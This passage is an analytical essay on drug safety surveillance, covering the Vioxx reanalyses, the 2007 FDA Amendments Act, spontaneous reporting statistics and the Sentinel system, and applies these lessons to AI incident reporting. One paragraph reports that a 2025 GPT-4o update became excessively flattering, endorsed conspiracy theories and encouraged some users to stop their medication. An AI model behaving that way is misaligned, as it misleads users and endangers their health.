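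Psaty and Kronmal used documents from lawsuits against Merck, in which Kronmal had worked for a plaintiff's lawyer, so their interpretation should be read with some caution. The difference between the two sets of numbers doesn't depend on that interpretation, because both sets came from Merck.

### Two later reanalyses

In November 2004 a team led from the University of Berne pooled the trials of rofecoxib in arthritis and back pain, adding the results year by year to find out when the danger would have become visible. In 2009 Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues did something similar with all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials of the drug.

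| | Berne team, 2004 | Ross and colleagues, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and patients | 18 trials, 25,273 patients | 30 trials, 20,152 patients |
| Comparison | Naproxen, another painkiller or placebo | Placebo only |
| Outcome | Heart attack | Death from any cause, or a cardiovascular event due to a blood clot |
| Risk ratio at the end of 2000 (95% interval) | 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33) | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) |
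| Later risk ratios (95% interval) | 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) in 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) in June 2001; 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) in September 2004 |
| First date at which chance became an unlikely explanation | 2000 | June 2001 |

In both analyses, the pooled data pointed to a risk more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug, but the two teams had very different access to data. The Berne team used published articles and the FDA's files. The FDA could have done the same calculation at the time, so the result is evidence that the agency did not analyse the data it had. Ross's team needed data that emerged only through litigation. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that six of the trials Ross's team analysed were unpublished, and that 36 per cent of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe had never been included in any public safety analysis. Merck rejected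 the methods and conclusions of Ross's study, and all the study's authors were or had been consultants for people suing the company.

The Berne team also calculated the risk for ordinary patients. In the trials, rofecoxib would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people who took it. Among patients on Tennessee's public insurance programme for people with low incomes, who were much more likely to have heart disease already, it would cause one for every 70.

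### Why hindsight weakens the case

Both teams knew which drug to examine and which harm to look for. A regulator in 2000 had to watch many drugs for many harms. If it checked 50 harmless drugs for 20 possible harms each, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 25 of the 1,000 comparisons would suggest harm by chance. Checking again each year as data accumulated would produce more false alarms. The regulator could set a stricter threshold, but it would then detect real harms later.

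The early estimates were also less certain than the headline ratios suggest. In the Berne analysis, the risk was concentrated in trials against naproxen, where the ratio was 2.93. Against placebo it was 1.04, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12, so those trials could establish very little either way. The team showed that this difference might be due to chance, but in 2000 a cautious official could reasonably have kept the naproxen theory open. Ross's estimate fell from 2.18 to 1.35 within six months as more data arrived. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, a review in an Australian medical journal, notes that conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials was lacking before APPROVe.

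Access to more records would not necessarily have settled the matter either. LePendu, Iyer and colleagues (2012), in *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*, searched a Stanford hospital database for heart attacks among arthritis patients who took Vioxx. In doctors' notes, the odds of a heart attack were about twice as high with the drug. The diagnosis codes for the same patients gave an odds ratio of 1.52, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.67, so an overseer with only the coded records could have searched them thoroughly and found no clear signal.

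These objections count against the claim that the FDA should have banned Vioxx in 2000, but much less against the claim that it should have investigated, because a safety signal only needs to justify an investigation. A large placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart risk might have answered the question by 2002 or 2003.

Estimates of the harm from the delay are therefore very rough. Alomar, Palaian and colleagues (2019), in *Pharmacovigilance in perspective*, cite a figure of 88,000 to 139,000 Americans who had heart attacks or strokes because of Vioxx. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* suggests up to 1.3 million worldwide, by applying APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to 80 million users. That figure is probably far too high, because it assumes that everyone who ever took the drug had the same added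 risk as patients in a long trial. Only part of either total is due to the delay, since Vioxx was on sale for about 64 months, 39 of them after June 2001. If the harm was spread evenly, the American estimate implies 54,000 to 85,000 cases in those 39 months. Even with all the data, the FDA would probably have begun with a stronger warning or a new trial, and so prevented only some of those cases.

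### What the 2007 Act changed

Before 2007 the FDA had no broad power to make a company study a safety concern about a drug already on sale. It had to ask, and companies often agreed but did not finish the studies. *Drug Safety* (2006), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, cites an estimate that companies completed 17 per cent of post-approval studies in the mid-1980s and 24 per cent between 1991 and 2003. It also describes two eczema creams, Protopic and Elidel, which the FDA approved in 2000 and 2001. Reports of lymphoma and skin cancer followed. An FDA epidemiologist told the auditors that the agency had tried for several years to get long-term studies but that these were difficult to negotiate.

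The FDA could not afford to do such work itself. Its contracts for outside research on drug safety averaged about $1.1 million a year, while a single long-term safety trial would cost between $3 million and $7 million. GAO also found problems that new access rights would not solve. The FDA's drug safety office could only advise the office that approved drugs, had had eight directors in ten years, and did not track what happened to its staff's recommendations.

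This is the clearest link between a drug disaster and a change in the law. After congressional hearings on Vioxx and other drugs in 2004, two committee chairmen asked GAO for the audit. GAO suggested that Congress consider letting the FDA require studies, and later marked the suggestion as implemented because Congress had expanded the FDA's authority.

Under the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, the FDA can order a company to conduct a study if there is evidence of a serious risk. The agency must first conclude that adverse event reports and surveillance of health records will not answer the question, and it can demand a clinical trial only if a less burdensome study would not be enough. The Act set fines of up to $250,000 for a violation, rising to a maximum of $10 million in one proceeding if the company persists, which is about what Vioxx earned every day and a half in 2003.

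Companies must also register most clinical trials and submit the results to a public database. This rule might have made Ross's six unpublished trials public, though probably not the internal analysis of April 2001, which covered a trial still in progress. The Act also required the FDA to build a national system that uses health records to find drug risks, which became Sentinel.

The FDA has used these powers unevenly. It launched the Sentinel project in 2008, within a year of the Act, and *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018) lists searches of Sentinel data among the agency's regular tools. The FDA has also ordered many studies, but it appears to have rarely, if ever, fined companies for late ones. Even the threat of a fine is unlikely to worry a company with a very profitable drug, because the maximum is so small.

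### Whether earlier mandates work better

The best argument for an early mandate is that a regulator loses leverage once it approves a drug. A company that wants to start selling will accept conditions that it would resist once the drug is earning money. After approval, the FDA's main sanction was to withdraw the drug, which was too drastic for a dispute about an unfinished study. Even with Oraflex and Vioxx, the companies themselves ended sales. The agency did not formally withdraw approval of Oraflex until 2013, according to FDA's *Eli Lilly and Co.; Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application* (2013).

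Congress was slow to add powers missing from the original arrangement. GAO noted that numerous reviews over more than 30 years had found problems with how drugs were monitored after approval. But Congress did not give the FDA a general power to order studies until 2007, 45 years after it had required companies to keep records.

But acting early can also lock in the wrong categories. The 1962 and 1985 duties relied largely on reports of individual cases. Such reports work well for rare, distinctive harms, such as limb defects from thalidomide or liver failure in someone with no liver disease. They are poor at revealing extra heart attacks among elderly people, many of whom would have had one anyway. For Vioxx, the FDA needed comparisons between groups, which its reporting rules did not reliably supply. The two separate files in the Oraflex case are a smaller example of the same problem.

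Such categories can last a long time. Wiktorowicz and colleagues found that the FDA kept its own format for companies' periodic safety reports after other regulators agreed on a common one, so companies needed a waiver to use the international version. Needing a waiver is more a nuisance than a danger, but AI incident forms written in 2026 could become just as hard to change.

The historical record is also a biased sample. These three reforms are well known because disasters preceded them, and nobody holds hearings on a reporting duty that cost money for decades and revealed nothing. Some harms of regulation are similarly hard to see. GAO's earlier audit *FDA Drug Approval* found that approval took 20 months on average and delayed patients' access to important new drugs. The delay came from testing before sale, a heavier burden than sharing records, but the patients who went without a drug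 in those months were much less visible than the victims of Oraflex.

Some reporting duties also failed for years without anyone noticing. Alomar and colleagues describe what happened with pemoline, a drug for attention deficit disorder. The FDA received reports of 12 cases of jaundice and 6 deaths between 1975 and 1989, but the seriousness of the liver damage became clear only in 1996.

The bias also runs in the other direction, because a mandate that prevents a disaster leaves little to write about. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is famous only because the harm in other countries showed what would have happened. She relied on a power that Congress had granted 24 years earlier, after the sulfanilamide deaths, so the law that came too late to prevent those deaths was already in place for thalidomide.

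In 1962 Congress gave the FDA a broad right to safety records and let it specify the reports it wanted, so the agency could tighten the rules on foreign cases in 1985 by regulation. It had no comparable power over studies until Congress passed another Act after Vioxx. These three American reforms cannot prove a general rule about timing, but the difference between the last two favours legislating early for the basic right to obtain records and leaving the categories of report to rules that a regulator can revise.

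## Spontaneous reporting: how it finds harms and what it misses

The duties of 1962 and 1985 governed what drug companies did with reports of harm, but they had no effect until somebody suspected that a drug had hurt a patient and said so. Spontaneous reporting collects these suspicions from anyone who has them. *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance* (Adopo, Daynes and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the cornerstone of early detection even now, although it misses most of the harm medicines do. Public databases of AI incidents work in much the same way, except that the first outsider to link the harm to the product is often a journalist.

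### From a suspicion to a database

Suppose a patient's skin turns yellow ten days after they start a new antibiotic, and their doctor suspects the drug. A valid report must include an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. An age or a set of initials is enough to make the patient "identifiable", because it only has to show that the patient exists. The statement "this antibiotic damages livers" would not be a valid report, because it mentions no patient. The doctor can send test results later.

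The doctor can report to the authorities or to the manufacturer. In France, a regional centre evaluates the report and enters it in a national database, and the national drug agency coordinates the work. Staff code the reaction using MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms, so that "yellow skin" and "jaundice" count as the same reaction. Coding involves judgement, and if one coder chooses "jaundice" and another "hepatitis" for similar patients, a cluster of cases can be harder to see.

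The database may also contain several reports about the same patient's reaction, from the doctor, the manufacturer and perhaps a journal article. Staff and software look for duplicates by comparing ages, dates, drugs and reactions. They can miss duplicates, or mistake two patients with similar details for one.

Once a manufacturer has the four elements, it generally has 15 days to send a serious case to regulators. In the United States, this deadline covers only reactions that the drug's label does not already list. An international standard sets out how companies should handle such cases, and its latest version took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026 through the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025). The American version, FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data*, clarifies what companies should do with newer sources such as social media and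 the support programmes they run for patients.

Reviewers then check whether the timing fits, whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug, whether the reaction returned if the patient took it again, and whether something else could explain it. Formal scoring methods exist for this, but *Adverse drug reaction reporting and monitoring* (Mohsin, Alyami and colleagues, 2025) notes that none is a universally accepted standard and that assessors do not always agree.

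### Voluntary and compulsory reports

In most countries patients and clinicians, unlike manufacturers, report voluntarily. France, however, has required doctors to report since 1984 and pharmacists since 1995. This duty is hard to enforce because a doctor who doesn't report a suspicion usually leaves no record of it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that compulsory reports from medical device manufacturers make up 90 per cent of the reports in one FDA database. But manufacturers rarely see patients. Much of what they must report began as a complaint or a letter from someone who had no duty to report, so a high share of compulsory reports doesn't show that the harms were discovered because reporting was compulsory.

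Patients and professionals also report different things. Adopo and colleagues compared 67,526 reports from French patients with 371,653 from health professionals, covering 2011 to 2020. Only 26 per cent of the patients' reports concerned serious reactions, compared with 63 per cent of the professionals'. Patients took an average of 241 days to report, compared with 150 for professionals. But medication errors made up 4.6 per cent of patients' reports and only 2.0 per cent of professionals', and a system that accepted reports only from doctors would have missed some of the errors that patients reported.

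### Comparing reports with other reports

Large databases hold far too many cases for reviewers to look for patterns by reading alone. Analysts therefore use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether an event takes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. In this invented example, the database holds 100,000 reports:

| | Reports naming the event | Reports not naming it | All reports |
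|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 98,900 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of reports on drug A by its share of reports on the other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 0.02 ÷ 0.00101 ≈ 19.8

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds in place of shares:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (20 × 98,900) ÷ (980 × 100) ≈ 20.2

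The two are close because few reports in either row name the event. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the PRR runs from about 12 to 32, so chance is a poor explanation for the excess.

Both formulas count reports, not patients, so they do not show that drug A makes the event twenty times as likely. The same reports would give the same result whether ten thousand people took drug A or ten million. If drug A caused three times as many harms of every kind as other drugs, each harm would still make up an ordinary share of its reports, and the PRR would be about 1. Duplicates can also inflate the ratio. If the 20 reports were four copies each of five cases, removing the extra copies would reduce it to about 5. Mohsin and colleagues therefore treat these ratios as a way to generate hypotheses, because the ratios cannot establish cause or measure how often a reaction occurs. A high ratio is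 mainly useful for deciding which cases to read first.

### How much goes unreported

The standard estimate of how many drug reactions go unreported comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers looked intensively for drug reactions, for example by monitoring hospital patients, and then counted how many had reached a spontaneous reporting system. In the median study, 94 per cent had not. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

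In general practice, serious reactions were reported somewhat more often than reactions overall. The median share that went unreported was 80 per cent for serious reactions, across five studies, and 95 per cent for all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95 per cent. Even in the 19 studies that looked for a specific severe reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85 per cent.

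Some reactions that doctors could hardly overlook also go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets, is often fatal. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases over six years. The national monitoring programme received reports of about 4 per cent of them. But the same review cites a higher rate at an Australian hospital, where 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

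Regulators cannot correct for underreporting by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed amount, because its extent varies too much. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared Britain's Yellow Card reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction. Depending on the reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0 to 130 per cent of the number of hospital episodes. A figure above 100 per cent means that the hospital records were also incomplete, or that the two sources classified cases differently.

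These uncertainties multiply when someone calculates a rate. If between 2 and 18 per cent of cases reach the database, the 20 reports on drug A could represent anything from about 110 to 1,000 cases. If sales figures suggest between 100,000 and 200,000 users, the risk is somewhere between about 0.6 and 10 per 1,000, a range too wide for a doctor to give a patient useful advice.

### When publicity produces reports

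A sudden surge in reports can be as hard to interpret as underreporting. French patients filed 197 reports on levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, between 2011 and 2016. Between 2017 and 2020 they filed almost 35,000, about half of all the patient reports in Adopo and colleagues' study. Reports from health professionals on the same drug rose far less, from 5,724 to 8,068. In 2017, the press covered the drug heavily, the manufacturer changed the tablet's formula, and the health ministry opened a website for reporting reactions. It is impossible to tell from the counts how much of the increase came from a real problem and how much from attention or an easier form. The FDA had to consult records of use to interpret a similar surge in bleeding reports on the blood thinner dabigatran.

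A flood of reports can also hide a problem with a different drug. Suppose publicity about another product adds 1,000 reports of the event in the table above. The comparison row now has 1,100 such reports out of 100,000, and drug A's PRR falls from 19.8 to 1.8. A reviewer working down a ranked list might then never reach drug A, even though nothing about it has changed.

### Why striking harms still come to light

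Regulators rely on spontaneous reports despite these weaknesses because it takes very few of them to detect a rare and distinctive harm.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 100 users in a year, when only one would otherwise have had it. If 94 per cent of cases go unreported, regulators still receive six reports, which is alarming for such a rare condition. Six reports of a common event, such as the heart attacks that Vioxx caused, would look like coincidence.

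The method is also cheap, because it uses observations that doctors and patients have already made, and nobody has to decide beforehand which harm to look for. A few well-investigated cases can change practice. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reporting for AI, describes RADAR, a project in which American academics have investigated drug cases with regulators since 1998. RADAR identified reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that trials and routine reporting had missed, in some cases sooner than the FDA did alone, and led to changes in drug labels.

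### AI incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), probably the best-known public collection, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, based on 5,300 reports. It accepts submissions from anyone and includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches news coverage instead. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that most entries in such collections are news events that involve AI in some way, and that many concern misuse. For example, one AIID entry records that New Orleans police used banned facial-recognition software, but it provides little information about how the software behaves.

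An analyst would struggle to fill in the drug A table from this material, because each report would have to identify the model and version and describe the event in standard terms. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AIID hosts several classification schemes but that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Even with perfect classification, 1,200 incidents spread across every kind of AI would leave few for any one model. Wei and Heim add that most of the top contributors come from civil society and that the databases lack industry support, so they have no equivalent of the reports that drug manufacturers must file.

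*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the exposure denominator is missing here too. Press attention further distorts the counts, and the databases can add to that attention. In early 2026 an AIID blog post stated that fraud using deepfakes (faked audio or video of real people) had become a default business model. Four days later *The Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed it to a "study".

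### A test against compulsory data

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which a media-based database can be checked against better records. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the number of miles driven each year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these records as the closest available approximation of the truth and tested whether the AI Incident Database (AIID) alone would lead to similar conclusions.

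Abraham and colleagues borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic monitoring. They used fixed rules to assign each month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", based on the number of incidents and whether it was rising. They applied the rules separately to incidents in the AI Incident Database and to California's collision reports. The rules assigned both sources the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months.

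Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance. With 15.3 per cent observed and 9.7 per cent expected by chance, kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. Perfect agreement would give 1 and pure chance 0, so the researchers could learn almost nothing from the AIID about the phase that the compulsory data indicated.

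The design makes the result look a little worse than it is. The AIID had no incidents at all in 54 per cent of the months, which put them in the first phase. California had at least one collision every month, so those months could never match. Without them, the sources agree in 13 of 39 months, against roughly a fifth expected by chance, and kappa rises to about 0.15. That is still poor. (Abraham and colleagues count 85 months in all, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.)

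The two sources also disagree partly because they count different events. California's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would mention, while the AIID figures seem to include accidents in other states and accidents involving Tesla cars under human supervision. But anyone who uses a public database to judge a technology has the same difficulty, usually without official records to reveal it.

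The mileage figures also made it possible to estimate how the incident rate changed. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of AIID incidents stayed roughly flat while the estimated number per million miles fell, though the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret incident data with the help of statistics. They read the AIID's reports themselves and identified the robotaxi company Cruise's arrival in California in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as turning points. This only weakly supports using expert panels, because the researchers already knew what had happened to Cruise.

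### Two approaches to AI reporting

Gailmard and colleagues want a government-run reporting system that doesn't depend on news coverage. They drew on 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared 11 systems in areas from drug safety to cybersecurity. They recommend that the law require leading developers to report a narrow list of severe events, while users and other companies report milder harms voluntarily. Officials would revise the list as they learned more. Companies that reported promptly and honestly would be protected from penalties unless they had been wilfully negligent. Existing agencies would handle reports where they could, so the FDA would receive reports of AI failures in medical devices.

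A narrow list makes sense for an agency with few staff, since a broad one would overwhelm it with trivial complaints. But the paper's main argument for reporting is that reports reveal risks nobody foresaw, and nobody can list a harm they haven't foreseen. Voluntary reports would have to catch those harms, and experience with drugs suggests they would miss many. Gailmard and colleagues also accept that reports cannot show the size of a risk without usage statistics, so the system would need a second source of data from the start.

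Wei and Heim identify seven choices for lawmakers designing a reporting system, including who reports, whether near misses count and whether reporters can stay anonymous. They examine how nine American industries handled these choices, but don't recommend a single system. They warn mainly that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, because people who fear punishment don't report problems.

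American aviation deals with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports from pilots and other staff. The aviation regulator generally cannot use these reports to punish anyone, and NASA has received more than two million since 1975. When the railway regulator copied the scheme, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's example. Developers compete too hard to share information readily, and AI workers have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

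Spontaneous reporting is still worth pursuing because it can capture near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1 per cent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. A system that records only serious injuries would lose most of that information. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted way to collect near misses for AI.

Where reporting is compulsory, the exact wording of the rule matters a great deal. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

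### Who notices when an AI system does harm?

All of these designs depend on somebody recognising a harm, as Gailmard and colleagues concede. In medicine that person is often a doctor, who knows what the patient took, can see the injury, and has treated enough patients to know that it is unusual. With AI, these advantages are usually split among different people.

Users can sometimes detect a fault from what a system says to them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and people complained online that it had become excessively flattering. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that users find faults that developers' tests miss, but they also stress how unusual the case was. The flattery affected almost everyone, and the posts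 about it were funny. Complaints about a fault that harmed only a small group might never have spread. Someone whom a chatbot has talked into a delusion is also poorly placed to report it.

The company's automated monitors can check far more conversations than a person could, but they seldom record what happens afterwards. They also miss faults in the service itself. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent for other cloud services. Users were often the ones who spotted invalid outputs. The incidents were technical failures, not injuries. Almost half of the services were still in development or preview, so the monitoring may well have improved since. Sidhu and colleagues think that detecting harms spread thinly across many people depends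 entirely on reports from those affected.

The closest equivalent to the doctor is a professional who uses an AI tool at work. Dai and colleagues describe a reporting system for an AI scribe, which writes up medical appointments. Clinicians send the hospital their comments, the scribe's text and their corrections to it. Because they were at the appointment, they can tell when the note is wrong. The hospital can then look for patterns across reports, such as repeated errors with medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

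When a person uses a chatbot alone at home, nobody else is there to notice harm. A psychiatrist might eventually see several patients with similar delusions, but would connect them to chatbots only by asking about chatbot use as routinely as about medicines. Even then, the reports might not trigger a warning. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied eight criteria for raising an alarm to ten real and constructed incidents, and found that judging incidents one at a time misses harms that accumulate, including psychological harm from using AI.

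People who do notice a problem will probably tell the company first. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81 per cent of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and only 10 per cent a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, most first-hand accounts will go to whoever runs the app. Wei and Heim also found that some developers have no channel for receiving such accounts.

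Drug law addresses this by requiring manufacturers to pass on the complaints they receive. Lawmakers could do the same for AI, and some already require companies to report serious incidents. But if the duty covers only serious incidents, the company decides which complaints qualify before anyone outside has read them.

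## Active surveillance: counting harms in records of use

Active surveillance means searching records of use for harms. It works even if nobody suspects the product. If an insurer pays for a patient's blood thinner in March and for a hospital stay with internal bleeding in June, its files contain both events, even if no doctor connected them. The files also cover patients who took the drug and had no bleeding, so an investigator can calculate the rate of bleeding among patients who took it.

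The US system is called Sentinel. The 2007 Act required the FDA to gain access to records on 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. The targets did not bind insurers, so the FDA had to recruit them. Many organisations were initially wary of sharing valuable and sensitive data, according to the FDA's *Sentinel Program Interim Assessment (FY 15)* (2015), written by an outside adviser. A pilot called Mini-Sentinel began in 2009, and by October 2014 it had 19 data partners with records on 178 million people. The full system opened in February 2016.

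In September 2026, the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reported that about 138.7 million people had records that were still growing as of October 2025. The database holds 1.5 billion person-years of records. The Sentinel Initiative also counts 541.5 million patient identifiers, more than the population of the United States, because people who change insurers may receive a new one.

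### How a query runs

The FDA does not hold these records. It uses distributed queries, meaning questions that each data holder runs on its own records, returning only summary results. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes the procedure, which has four main steps:

1. Each data partner, usually a health insurer, converts a copy of its records to a common data model. This is a fixed set of tables, with the same layout everywhere, for such things as enrolment, prescriptions dispensed, diagnoses and procedures.
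2. The FDA specifies the drug, the comparison drug, the harm, the dates and the patients to exclude. An operations centre, which Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute set up with the FDA, turns this into a program, mostly from standard modules, and sends it to the partners.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own computers, reviews the output, removes direct identifiers and returns summary tables.
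4. The operations centre combines the tables and reports to the FDA.

The enrolment table is essential because its dates show which periods an investigator can count as time at risk. If a patient has no record of a heart attack in 2024, they may not have had one, or they may have moved to another insurer.

Because the layout is standard, the FDA can repeat a query with little extra work as data accumulate. In June 2014, for example, it had Mini-Sentinel send 15 data partners an earlier query about bleeding, updated to include records up to June 2013.

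### Pooling the answers

Suppose three data holders run a program that counts cases of liver failure among users of a new drug:

| Data holder | Events | Exposed patient-years | Events per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40,000 | 3.0 |
| B | 5 | 25,000 | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | 15,000 | 2.0 |
| All three | 20 | 80,000 | 2.5 |

The pooled rate is the total number of events divided by the total exposure, 20 ÷ 80,000, or 2.5 per 10,000 patient-years. Averaging the three rates would give 2.3, because it weights C's small population as heavily as A's. If the rate among users of a comparison drug is 1.0 per 10,000, the rate ratio is 2.5 ÷ 1.0 = 2.5.

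Pooling also makes chance a less likely explanation. At the comparison rate, C would expect 1.5 events and would see three or more by chance about one time in five. The three holders together would expect 8 events and would see 20 or more only about once in 4,000 times. The true rate could still be from about 1.5 to 3.9 per 10,000 (the 95 per cent interval, treating the comparison rate as exact).

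Small counts also create a privacy problem. If a table shows one case of liver failure among men aged 30 to 34 in a particular county, a neighbour may be able to work out who it was. Data holders therefore often withhold counts below a threshold, a practice called small-cell suppression. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, does not allow users of its data to publish counts from 1 to 10. If B and C followed that rule when they answered the query, the investigator would know only that the total was between 14 and 32 and the rate ratio between 1.75 and 4.0. The holders can avoid this loss of precision by giving exact counts in confidence to the operations centre, which then publishes only the pooled total of 20.

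### Confounding

A rate ratio of 2.5 does not prove that the drug causes liver failure, because its users may differ from the people who take the comparison drug, a problem called confounding. Suppose liver failure occurs at a rate of 4 per 10,000 patient-years in people over 65 and 0.5 in younger people, whichever drug they take. If four in seven users of the new drug are over 65, but only one in seven users of the comparison drug, the overall rates will be 2.5 and 1.0, and the difference will be due entirely to age.

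Investigators can compare people of the same age, but the two groups usually differ in dozens of ways at once. A common solution is the propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with a given age, medical history and other characteristics would receive one drug and not the other. Investigators then match patients with similar scores, or give some patients more weight, so that the two groups resemble each other.

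*Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* (Bradley, Simon and colleagues, 2026) used weighting in a Sentinel study of more than 173,000 patients under 65 taking one of three newer blood thinners. Before weighting, 8.3 per cent of patients on apixaban had chronic kidney failure, compared with 4.6 per cent on rivaroxaban. After weighting, the two groups were very similar on everything the researchers measured, and patients on rivaroxaban had 1.92 times the rate of stomach and gut bleeding of those on apixaban (95 per cent interval 1.54 to 2.39).

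Weighting can balance only the patient characteristics that the records contain. Insurance claims seldom show whether a patient smokes or buys aspirin without a prescription, and both could affect the result. Some harms were also rare even in a study this large. Only seven or eight of the about 20,000 patients on dabigatran, the third drug, had bleeding in the brain, so the estimates for that harm were very imprecise.

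### Dabigatran: a surge in reports

The FDA approved dabigatran, sold as Pradaxa, in October 2010 to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The usual treatment had been warfarin, in use for nearly 60 years. Both drugs make blood clot less easily, so the FDA expected some reports of bleeding. But it received many reports of serious and fatal bleeding, at a higher rate than for warfarin (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013, *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*). In the approval trial of 18,000 patients, serious bleeding had been about equally common on the two drugs.

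The agency checked this with a Mini-Sentinel query covering people with atrial fibrillation who started either drug between October 2010 and the end of 2011. They had to have been insured for the previous six months, with no blood thinner use or recorded bleeding in that time. Limiting the query to new users matters because someone who has taken warfarin for ten years has already shown they tolerate it. The program then counted hospital diagnoses of bleeding in the brain, stomach or gut.

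FDA (2012) announced that the bleeding rate was 1.8 to 2.6 times higher on warfarin than on dabigatran, and that looser entry criteria gave similar results. The agency left its advice to doctors unchanged, and the Pink Sheet's *Mini Sentinel Alleviates FDA Concern Over Pradaxa Bleeding Issue* (2012) reported that the pilot's data were a "driving factor" in that decision. According to NEJM Journal Watch (2013), Southworth and colleagues at the FDA called the surge in reports an example of "stimulated reporting". Doctors watch a new drug closely and report what they see, but few report bleeding on warfarin because the risk is already well known.

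### Criticism of the dabigatran analysis

The query did not adjust for age or other illnesses, as the FDA stated at the time. No one had checked the diagnosis codes against medical records either. The query found about half as much serious bleeding on dabigatran as on warfarin, which looks a little too good because a randomised trial had found similar rates for the two drugs. Doctors may well have given the new drug to healthier patients and kept frail ones on warfarin.

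Later studies adjusted for such differences:

| Analysis | Patients | Adjusted? | Dabigatran compared with warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Sentinel query, 2012 | About 10,600 new dabigatran users, plus warfarin users | No | Less bleeding in the stomach and gut, and less in the brain |
| FDA's Medicare study, 2014 | More than 134,000, all 65 or older | Yes | Stomach and gut 1.28 times the rate; brain 0.34 |
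| Independent Medicare study, 2014 | 1,302 on dabigatran, 8,102 on warfarin | Yes | Major bleeding 1.58 times the rate; brain 0.32 |
| Later Sentinel study | 25,289 matched pairs | Yes | No difference outside the brain; less in the brain |

The independent researchers faulted the FDA for relying on a study that did not adjust for important differences between patients, according to MDedge's *Dabigatran raises major bleeding risk*. Their own study found major bleeding in 9 per cent of patients on dabigatran and 5.9 per cent of those on warfarin, as I.M. Matters' *Greater bleeding risk with dabigatran than warfarin in Medicare patients* (2014) reports. The risk was especially high for African-American patients and those with chronic kidney disease.

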